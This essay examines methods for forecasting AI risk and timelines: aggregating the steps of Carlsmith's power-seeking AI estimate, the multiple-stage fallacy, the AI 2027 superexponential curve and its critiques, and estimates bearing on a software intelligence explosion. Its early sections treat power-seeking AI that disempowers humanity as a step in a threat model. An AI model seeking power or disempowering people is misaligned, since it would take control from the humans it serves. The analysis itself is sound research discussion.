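The same adjustment could matter for Carlsmith's estimate. Suppose the probabilities of his two 40% steps, on the difficulty of making AI safe and on whether it disempowers humanity, are each equally likely to be 10% or 70%. If the two probabilities are independent, the total remains 5.1%. If they are high or low together, it rises to 8.0%. Carlsmith asks for the probability of each step given the earlier ones, so a forecaster who believed the two were high or low together, and correctly accounted for it, would have put the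 later step at 62.5%.

In Froolow's survey, picking each answer from a different person removed the link between the steps. One commenter showed how much this could matter by imagining two forecasters, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives each of six steps a 10% chance, for a combined risk of one in a million. Bjorn gives each step 99%, for a combined risk of 94%. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be right should put the risk at 47%. But if a computer picks one of their answers at random for each step, the products average 2.6%.

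Froolow responded by calculating each respondent's total separately:

| How the answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer from a random person | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Missing answers explain a little of the difference between the rows. The rest suggests that people who gave one step a high probability tended to give other steps high probabilities too. This could reflect their views of how the world works, such as expecting AI to improve in sudden jumps, which would make several steps more likely at once. In that case, a planner should keep each person's answers together. If some people simply give gloomier answers on surveys, mixing answers from different people may remove some of the error. The survey cannot separate the two explanations, but the choice of average matters much more than the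 choice between rows.

### Whether many steps build in a low answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to this kind of estimate in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. He argues that someone can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into stages, giving each stage a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination in 2016. A 50% chance at each stage gives Trump a 1.6% chance of winning the nomination.

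Trump's win does not by itself show that a low forecast was unreasonable. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a longer discussion of the idea, accepts that Silver may have been right to start with a low probability and places the likely error in the last two stages. If Trump had passed the first four, he was probably a much stronger candidate than Silver thought, so his chance of passing each of the last two should have been well above 50%. The same adjustment raised the probability of the second step from 50% to 82%.

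People also avoid probabilities close to 100%. A forecaster who believes that each of six stages has a 95% chance should reach an overall probability of 74%. If the forecaster writes 80% for each because it feels safer, the result drops to 26%. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016), a reply to Yudkowsky, summarises another worry, that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

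Carlsmith accepts that these biases exist, but points out that using fewer steps can also mislead. People answering a single question about catastrophe can overlook how many separate things have to go wrong, and some outcomes do require many steps. To check his estimate, he restated the argument in three steps, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product is 4.6%, close to the original 5.1%. This is a weak test, as he more or less admits, because he was already used to the six-step version.

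*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports estimates from superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests. Their median probabilities for the six steps leading to an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI multiply to about 0.2%, but their overall estimate for the same catastrophe was 1%.

That fivefold gap could arise because multiplying steps biases the answer downward, but a gap can also appear when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people each judge two steps. The first gives them 90% and 10%, the second gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 10% to both. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives 1%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. A fair test would compare each person's product with the same person's direct estimate. In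 Froolow's survey, the direct estimates roughly matched the products for the group as a whole, although people who answer both kinds of question may try to make their answers agree.

Carlsmith also accepts that his product is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. For example, an AI system might seek power even if nobody had a strong incentive to build it. He would add perhaps one or two percentage points for such cases.

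Forecasters who try to correct for this by listing alternative routes can make the opposite mistake, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. Ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, give a 65% chance of disaster overall. If the routes all depend on the same cause, the overall chance could be as low as 10%. Correlation therefore makes a disaster more likely when every step has to happen and less likely when any one route is enough.

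Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct if each one takes full account of the earlier steps. Cutting the number of steps does not guarantee this. When Froolow merged some steps to leave four, the headline figure hardly changed, but very low-risk forecasts became somewhat less common.

### What it is worth to know which world one is in

Froolow was less concerned with the 1.6% than with the finding that most of the forecasts were low and a few were very high. In a reply to a commenter, Froolow compared this to buying a house in an area where some homes have bad wiring. The average house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, but the chance is 50% for houses wired by an electrician named Smith and 1% for the rest. If possible, the owner should immediately find out who wired the house, because a house that Smith wired needs new wiring and any other house needs very little. Otherwise,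 the owner should insure it as a 10% risk.

Economists call the expected gain from finding out before acting the value of information. In the example with two independent steps, a planner who knows nothing more takes the precaution and pays 0.2. With perfect information, the planner would take it only in the world where the risk is 0.81. The average loss would then be (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.0975, so the information is worth about 0.10, or half the cost of the precaution. Less complete information is worth less:

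| What the planner learns before choosing | Average loss | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | |
| The first step's probability, from a study that is right 80% of the time | 0.165 | 0.035 |
| The first step's probability for certain | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Both probabilities for certain | 0.0975 | 0.1025 |

Learning about one step provides almost three-quarters of the possible gain. But a study of that step has no value if it is right less than 62.5% of the time, because the planner should then take the precaution whatever the study finds.

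Froolow's own results support the same conclusion. Suppose a precaution costs 5% of the loss from a catastrophe. The arithmetic mean risk of 9.65% is enough to justify it. A planner who could learn the true risk would skip the precaution in the half of cases where the risk is below 3%, for an expected saving of at least 2% of the loss. Averaged over all cases, perfect information would therefore be worth at least 1% of the loss, a fifth of what the precaution costs. Research into whether people are in a high-risk or low-risk world can be valuable even if the average risk is high enough to justify acting now.

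Froolow compared the low-risk forecasts with the high-risk ones to find out what to study. The most useful question was whether AI systems that had begun to seek power could then disempower humanity. Self-described experts put the chance of this at about 75%, while the other respondents put it at about 50%. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) applies a similar comparison to 100,000 combinations of parameters for the spread of life. In the combinations where silence from aliens is unsurprising, life usually takes a long time to appear and to develop beyond primitive forms, and advanced civilisations tend not to last. The other parameters differ only slightly, so learning more about them would do little to explain the silence.

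This use of Froolow's forecasts assumes that differences between people's answers correspond to differences between possible worlds. But someone may answer 50% because they think the outcome could easily go either way, or because they don't know whether the problem is easy or hard. As one commenter noted, the survey could not distinguish these cases. Research could resolve much more of the uncertainty in the second case.

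Another commenter pointed out that the spread of risks also does not show how much people can do about them. Suppose a quarter of respondents think a step almost certainly won't happen and the rest think it almost certainly will. They may disagree about a fact nobody can change, such as how hard the technical problem is, or about whether careless companies will be able to build advanced AI, which governments could influence. In the second case, a planner should include the effect of new rules when comparing actions instead of waiting to find out which group is right.

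Research takes time, and the precaution may become more expensive while the planner waits. In the two-step example, assuming nothing goes wrong in the meantime, waiting for perfect information is worthwhile if the precaution will later cost less than 0.61, about three times its present price of 0.2. If the precaution will no longer be available by then, the planner should pay for it now.

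## How the shape of the progress curve decides when advanced AI arrives

Averaging over a model's parameters does not change its equation. Anyone forecasting when AI will reach a given level of ability still has to choose a type of curve to extend, and two curves that fit the past equally well can give dates years apart. The AI 2027 group and its critics have argued about this choice since 2025.

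### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) supports its story with a forecast of when a company would have a "superhuman coder". This is AI as productive as the company's coding staff would be if every member were as good as the best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic made the forecast in two ways. The simpler one extrapolates METR's time horizon.

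In early 2025, AI could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Jurkovic and Lifland started from this time horizon, and each chose the one that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose 1.5 working months (about 250 hours), and Lifland chose 10 working years (about 20,000 hours) to allow for the limitations of METR's tests. The forecast is the date when the curve reaches the chosen level, plus a few months for the AI to become cheap enough.

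In the median case, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9 months. Each forecaster gave about 40% of the weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, and about 40% to a superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The model then speeds up both curves because it assumes that AI helps more and more with AI research, so even the curve labelled exponential grows faster than exponentially.

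### A curve that reaches infinity

The superexponential curve has a simple formula. Let T0 be the length of the first doubling and a the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings take T0, T0(1 − a), T0(1 − a)² and so on, so the first n of them take:

t = T0 × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

Solving for n gives the number of doublings completed by time t:

n = ln(1 − at/T0) / ln(1 − a)

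The time horizon H starts at H0 and doubles n times, so H = H0 × 2^n, which is the same as:

H(t) = H0 × (1 − at/T0)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

When a is 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. The term in brackets falls to zero as t approaches T0/a, which is 45 months when T0 is 4.5 months. Because the exponent is negative, the time horizon becomes infinite at that point. H0 does not appear in T0/a, so the date does not depend on what AI could do at the start.

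Without any help from AI in research, the two curves grow like this:

| Months from the start | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 9,900 hours (5 working years) |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The required level also affects the arrival date much less on the superexponential curve. Lifland's level is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's. On the exponential curve, AI reaches Jurkovic's level after 45 months and Lifland's after 73. On the superexponential curve, it reaches them after 29 and 37 months.

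### Fifteen nanoseconds

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025) describes a test in which a Reddit user ran the code with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median was 2035.

A start 60 billion times lower requires 36 extra doublings. These would take over 13 years on the exponential curve, at 4.5 months each, but they delay reaching Lifland's level by only eight months on the superexponential curve. This difference probably explains why the peak stayed so early while the median was so late. The peak is in 2026 rather than 2028 because the simulation also draws shorter doubling times and adds the speed-up from AI. If the first doubling takes 2.5 months, the curve becomes infinite after 25 months even without that speed-up.

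A curve can be useful over a short period even if it eventually breaks down, as titotal accepts. The model also stops using the curve once the time horizon reaches the required level. But the forecast's peak hardly depends on what AI can do today, so measurements of AI have little influence on it, and the forecasters needed another reason to believe in the curve.

METR's 11 data points are not enough to show which curve progress follows. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters. The first was the superexponential formula, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last. In the second, the growth rate rises steadily, so the time horizon never becomes infinite. The two curves fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 the time horizon is infinite on the first and only a few months on the second.

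titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust, and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' levels:

| Assumption | Jurkovic's level | Lifland's level |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential, at the pace of 2024–25 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
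| Growth rate rises steadily | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential, at the pace of 2019–25 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The mid-2026 dates have since failed. In August 2026 even Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was still 15 months away.

The model's assumption about how much AI speeds up progress also causes problems. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic improvements by 3% to 30%. The equation makes the whole pace of progress grow exponentially, so it gives too slow a pace for past years. One reader suggested treating progress as the sum of a human part and an AI part, with only the AI part growing exponentially. The AI part would then shrink towards zero in earlier years, while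 the human part would stay the same.

### What the forecasters conceded and what they kept

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not represent the model's typical results, and that they should have explained that the exponential case also bends upwards. They also stopped counting the shrinking delay between AI companies training models and releasing them as evidence for the superexponential curve. A shrinking delay bunches release dates together, which makes progress look faster than it is.

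They did not accept that the model needed more data before publication. Some important causes have no good data yet, and they preferred to estimate these rather than leave them out. They called their choice of superexponential function fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible. They also held that, if one accepted the rest of the model, superhuman coders had more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 even without built-in superexponential growth.

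One of their remaining arguments is that long tasks do not require many more skills than medium ones. Going from one-week projects to one-year projects may require less learning than going from one-hour jobs to one-week projects. Each step is between five and six doublings, but under the 10% rule, going from a week to a year takes about 60% as long as going from an hour to a week. titotal doubts that the argument holds for AI, which learns from examples and has far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

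The other argument is that if AI eventually outperforms people at tasks of every length, its time horizon should be infinite. The forecasters did not endorse this argument in the original report, but by December 2025 the AI Futures Project gave it as a reason for using a superexponential curve. The argument fails on METR's definition, because the time horizon depends on how often AI succeeds, not on whether it outperforms people. People fail more often at longer tasks, so an AI could outperform them at every length and still have a finite horizon.

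Kokotajlo prefers to define the horizon as the task length beyond which a company would do better to hire a person than use AI. Under this definition, exponential growth never produces AI that is better than people at tasks of every length, so anyone who expects such AI needs either a curve that reaches infinity or a sudden jump. This is a good reason to expect the horizon to become infinite at some point, but it does not show that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last rather than 2% less. The horizon would become infinite after 45 months at 10% and after 225 months at 2%.

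The final stretch of the curve is also hard to explain. With the median parameters, the time horizon rises from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, even without any help from AI. Companies could not add much computing power or data in that time.

### Averaging over different curves

A forecaster who cannot choose between curves can give each one a weight. The chance that AI arrives by some date is then the weighted average of the chances under each curve:

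P(arrival by t) = w1 × P1(arrival by t) + w2 × P2(arrival by t)

Averaging anything else can mislead. AI reaches Lifland's level after 37 months on one curve and 73 on the other. If each curve has half the weight, a five-year project has an even chance of finishing in time, but the average of 55 months makes it look as if the project will finish too late. Averaging the time horizons is worse, because after 45 months the average is infinite even if the superexponential curve has a weight of only 1%.

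New data should shift the weights, but the curves differ little until late. The superexponential curve and an exponential curve with a doubling time of 3.3 months both reach 38 hours after 24 months. After 12 months, the superexponential curve is at 1.9 hours and the exponential curve is at 3.1 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for a 50% success rate, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom, so the 1.6-fold gap between the curves at 12 months would be very hard to detect.

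The interval is so wide because the best AI systems now complete nearly all of METR's tasks. Creating longer tasks and timing people on them costs much more. Kokotajlo worried in late 2025 that METR would largely give up measuring time horizons by 2027, just when the difference between the curves would become obvious.

Changes in the doubling time are ambiguous evidence about the curve's shape. Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gives a doubling time of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At 185 days, AI completes about two doublings in a year, after which the 10% rule would predict a doubling time of 150 days. The superexponential curve therefore fits fairly well, but so does a single switch to a faster exponential.

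Kokotajlo leaned towards the switch in December 2025, even though he favoured a superexponential curve on theoretical grounds. Progress had also sped up on other tests, where he had no theoretical reason to expect it. In 2024, AI companies had begun to train their systems much more heavily by trial and error, and they could not keep expanding that training at the same rate. He expected growth to slow, but by April 2026 he and his colleagues found that it had not.

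### The rebuilt model

The AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025, now ties the time horizon to effective compute rather than directly to the calendar. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra computing power. The time horizon grows more slowly if the supply of chips or staff does, and faster if AI speeds up research. The curve is still superexponential, but now each doubling of the time horizon needs a smaller increase in effective compute than the last.

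The AI Futures Project compared the old and new models using Lifland's median parameters and superexponential growth in both. The superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group divided the five years roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
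| Computing power for experiments as a separate input | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old parameters predicted. Almost all the rest came from changes to the equations and to the expected supply of computing power and staff.

The largest item combines two corrections. In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of software research, software improved twice as fast forever, whereas in the new one the benefit fades because improvements become harder to find. The old model also overestimated the speed-up from partly capable AI. It assumed that AI halfway to a superhuman coder would provide half of the final speed-up on a logarithmic scale. For example, if AI speeds up research 1.1-fold today and will eventually speed it up 5-fold, the speed-up at the halfway point would be 2.3-fold. The new model gives a lower figure, with about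 half of the reduction due to fixing a bug and the other half to a less optimistic method.

The type of curve still mattered. With Kokotajlo's parameters, replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about 4 months seen in recent data, the exponential curve put it in 2030. Someone who rejected the superexponential curve but accepted the recent pace would therefore have predicted a date close to Kokotajlo's original one.

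However, he doubted that he should keep the other parameters fixed. The time horizon that an Automated Coder needs depends on what a time horizon means, and he interprets time horizons differently if the curve never reaches infinity. Three months later he cut the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every 4 months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months on an exponential curve.

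### Three ways to anchor the forecast

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project wanted to depend less on time horizons. Kokotajlo had wondered whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one month or 100 years, a difference of about ten doublings, or 41 months at 4 months per doubling. The group therefore added two other ways of estimating how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires.

The first uses coding speed-up, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. A factor of 1 means no help, so the group tracks the factor minus 1. In a simplified version, this quantity grows exponentially:

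months until arrival = T × log2((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

T is the doubling time, U_now is the present speed-up and U_AC is the speed-up that an Automated Coder would provide. Kokotajlo's medians were 5 months, 2 and 20. The answer is 5 × log2(19), or 21 months, which Lifland and colleagues give as May 2028. Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Assumption | Months until arrival |
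|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| An Automated Coder gives a 32-fold speed-up, not 20-fold | 25 |
| The doubling time is 3.5 months, not 5 | 15 |
| The present speed-up is 1.04, not 2 | 44 |

The required level matters much less than it does for time horizons, but the present speed-up matters a great deal. Estimates of it vary widely. A METR study found speed-ups between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in April 2026. Kokotajlo regarded 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value.

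Converting a coding speed-up into a research speed-up takes another equation. METR (2026) multiplies the amounts of coding and other work, each raised to a power equal to its share of researchers' time. If coding takes half the time and AI increases its output eightfold, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If instead every project needed a fixed amount of each kind of work, research would speed up only 1.8 times, because the non-coding half would take as long as before.

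The remaining method uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on a general index of AI capability. The index was rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extended this relationship and guessed how much revenue a company would have when it first automated coding. They expected revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. Revenue also depends on factors such as profit margins and how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

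The model runs each method separately and takes a weighted mixture of the results. All three forecasters gave the most weight to coding speed-up, because its required level is clearest and its growth seems closest to exponential. The methods gave similar dates, so the exact weights made little difference.

### How much the agreement is worth

The agreement between the methods is some evidence for the dates they give, because an error in METR's time horizons would not affect the revenue figures, and three unrelated guesses could easily have been ten years apart.

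But the methods share the rest of the model, including its projections of chips and staff. If effective compute grew at half the expected rate, the remaining wait would roughly double under every method.

Although all three forecasters used the same model and the same three methods, the results differed more between forecasters than between methods. After adjustments by hand, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027 and his 90th percentile was April 2030. Brendan Halstead's were January 2029 and January 2050, and Lifland's were January 2030 and October 2070. Lifland had seen the results of the simplified speed-up model before he chose his parameters for that method.

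A better test would be for a different group to build its own model and choose its own parameters. Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model is partly independent, but Kwa took some of its parameters from other models.

### What happened in November 2026

Events soon showed that all three methods could miss a speed-up in AI progress. METR investigated Anthropic and concluded that progress there had accelerated. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that the company's models had gained about 29 points a year on an internal index since October 2025, up from about 15. The new pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

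METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. The AI Futures Project multiplied the extra 0.9 by 80% to get about 0.7, which implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Its model had given a speed-up that large a very low probability. If the true acceleration were 1.1, the speed-up from AI would be only 1.08, which would hardly have been surprising.

Even these points can support more than one curve. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws them as a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace, and reports that this also fits the data well. A jump that comes from building a larger model need not happen again, so this version gives less reason to expect further acceleration.

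Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulation runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. They also tried several simpler extrapolations. The dates below are for a superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers:

| Method | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
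| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Speed-up in software research per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Filtering runs is a sensible way to use new evidence because it gives more weight to the parameters that predicted it. But so few runs matched that the new forecast depends on parameter combinations that the group had recently given little weight. Filtering also cannot add causes missing from the model. When the group also required runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the forecast dates became later because the remaining runs had been accelerating less steeply.

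When advanced AI arrives now depends heavily on whether the acceleration continues. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation in which it compounds implies superintelligence within a year. Work that would have taken three years at the old pace takes 19 months at a steady 1.9 times that pace. If the pace also doubles every year, the work takes 13 months, and if it doubles every six months, 10 months. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There’s No Time* that small changes in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

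Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts METR's report as evidence about automating AI research but not about what follows. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at nearly everything as one more stage of the same process. People who expect a longer wait often dispute this, because AI may need data from other fields that a faster research department cannot collect. METR's findings give forecasters who already doubted the step no new reason to accept it.

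Other critics question whether tests reflect real work. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of the software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the results were easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. For 90% reliability, he expected a time horizon of only hours or days. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizon with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as those the companies found in their own work.

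How much a 40-fold gap matters depends on the curve. The gap is just over five doublings, which take about 21 months on an exponential curve with a 4-month doubling time. On a superexponential curve that starts with a 4-month doubling and has ten more doublings to go, the same gap adds only six months. Naam also found that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Slower growth would cause a delay on either curve. If the current doubling time is 8 months instead of 4, even the superexponential curve takes 80 months instead of 40 to reach an infinite horizon.

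## How two equations fitted to the same data disagree about an intelligence explosion

Better AI can design still better AI, but researchers of any kind have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. A software-only intelligence explosion would be runaway progress from better algorithms alone, with a fixed supply of chips. It could happen if extra thinking can make up for scarce computing power. Otherwise, progress will slow once researchers have more ideas than they can test.

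Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ by fitting two equations to the same data from four AI companies. An intelligence explosion is possible under one equation but implausible under the other.

### From labour and computing power to research effort

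Both equations use a production function with constant elasticity of substitution:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

F is research effort, K is the computing power available for research, L is labour (human or AI), and γ is the weight on computing power. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), the form Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model uses.

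Suppose γ is 0.5 and computing power stays fixed while AI multiplies the amount of labour. Research effort then grows by these factors:

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 320,000 |

Below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can break through.

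Research effort then improves the algorithms. If A is their quality, the speed of improvement is:

A′ = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here θ is a constant. The exponent φ sets how past progress affects further progress, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for the duplicated work when many researchers work at once. Once AI can replace human researchers, the number of AI researchers that a company can run on the same chips grows in proportion to A, so L grows with A. Whether progress explodes depends on the total power to which A is then raised:

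| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | Example: growth in A after 4.6 years |
|---|---|---|
| σ < 1 | φ > 1 | 10-fold |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 32-fold |
| σ > 1 | φ + λ > 1 | Infinite |

When σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, so growth can accelerate only if discoveries speed up later discoveries enough. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed human staff could then have set off an explosion without AI. When σ is 1, more labour always helps, but the fixed computing power reduces its effect. When σ is above 1, research effort eventually grows in proportion to labour, and the limit on computing power no longer affects whether growth can accelerate.

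The example uses φ = 0.4, λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, with algorithms that initially improve threefold a year. If that rate held steady, they would improve about 150-fold. So with every other number the same, the elasticity determines whether progress slows down or keeps accelerating.

### Two estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from what companies bought. A company that keeps its costs down will use more computing power per employee as chips become cheaper relative to wages. If the relative price changes tenfold, computing power per employee should also change tenfold when σ is 1, about 380-fold when σ is 2.58, and not at all when σ is 0. The equation is:

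ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of computing power. The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. The tables report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although these ranges add up to only 25 company-years.

Headcounts came from the data firm PitchBook and include staff who do no research. The best wage figures came from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI, and the rest came from job advertisements and salary websites. For the price of computing power, Whitfill and Wu used chip rental rates and guessed which chips each company had. To estimate research computing power, they divided estimates of each company's training computing power by three because, according to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024.

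This equation gave a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. But it treats a given amount of computing power as equally useful for research however large the leading models become. In the other equation, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its main models:

E = x × K / T

T is the computing power used for training, and x measures how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. When research and training budgets both grow tenfold, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. This version adds ln(T) to the first equation as a second explanatory variable, and the resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.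 If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

| Data used | σ with computing power as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

In the first column, these results differ more than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they call them qualitatively similar. An elasticity of 0.89 implies complements, while 2.58 implies substitutes. The estimate of 1.49 has a standard error of 0.67, so it is also compatible with complements. The case for an explosion is therefore shaky even under the equation that favours it.

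### Why the better fit does not settle it

The equation with frontier experiments explains 98% of the variation in computing power per employee, and the simpler one explains 86%. Adding a variable can never make such a fit worse, and here it was almost certain to make the fit much better, because Whitfill and Wu set research computing power at a third of training computing power, which puts training computing power on both sides of the equation. If training computing power varied seven times as widely as headcount on a logarithmic scale and the two were unrelated, the equation would still explain 98% of the variation.

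Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the simpler equation were right, adding training computing power should leave σ unchanged, but σ clearly changed. The shared variable weakens this argument too, because any error in the training estimates enters both sides, which tends to push σ towards zero even if the simpler equation is correct.

The fixed ratio of one third is the weakest assumption in the paper, because the true ratio may have changed over the decade. A constant error would do no harm, since it would change only the constant in each equation. With a fixed ratio, the number of frontier experiments is the same for every company in every year, apart from x, so the data contain no variation in the input whose effect the second equation is meant to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason.

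*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That 9 to 1 ratio is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu used for the same company and year. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but the gap shows how little outsiders know about this input.

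As with the progress curves, a planner who can't choose between the equations should average the probabilities they lead to, not the elasticities. The average elasticity is 1.24, which suggests that an explosion is possible but doesn't show that one equation practically rules it out. If the two equations are equally likely to be right, and φ + λ has a 50% chance of exceeding 1, the probability of an explosion is about 25%.

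### How strong the feedback is today

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, ask how much one improvement in AI contributes to the next, which avoids choosing a production function. Acceleration is self-sustaining if progress speeds up without any growth in human staff or computing power. For this to happen, a one-point gain in capability has to lead to at least one more point.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both recently grown about threefold each year. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. Each one-point gain must therefore raise research effort by about 15% to produce the next one, since 15 × 0.065 is roughly 1.

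Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold speed-up. Even if that is accurate, it amounts to only 9% per point, compounded, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

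The margin depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Their paper also lists an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Using that figure instead of threefold, with the same growth in inputs, lowers the threshold from 15% to 7%, below the observed 9%. But research inputs may also have grown faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

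*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a reason to think the efficiency figures are too high. Some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If a company discovers such an algorithm and then builds a bigger model, part of the measured gain comes from the extra computing power, which would not be available in a software-only explosion. Davidson expects the error to be small if companies measure progress every few months, because training runs grow little in that time.

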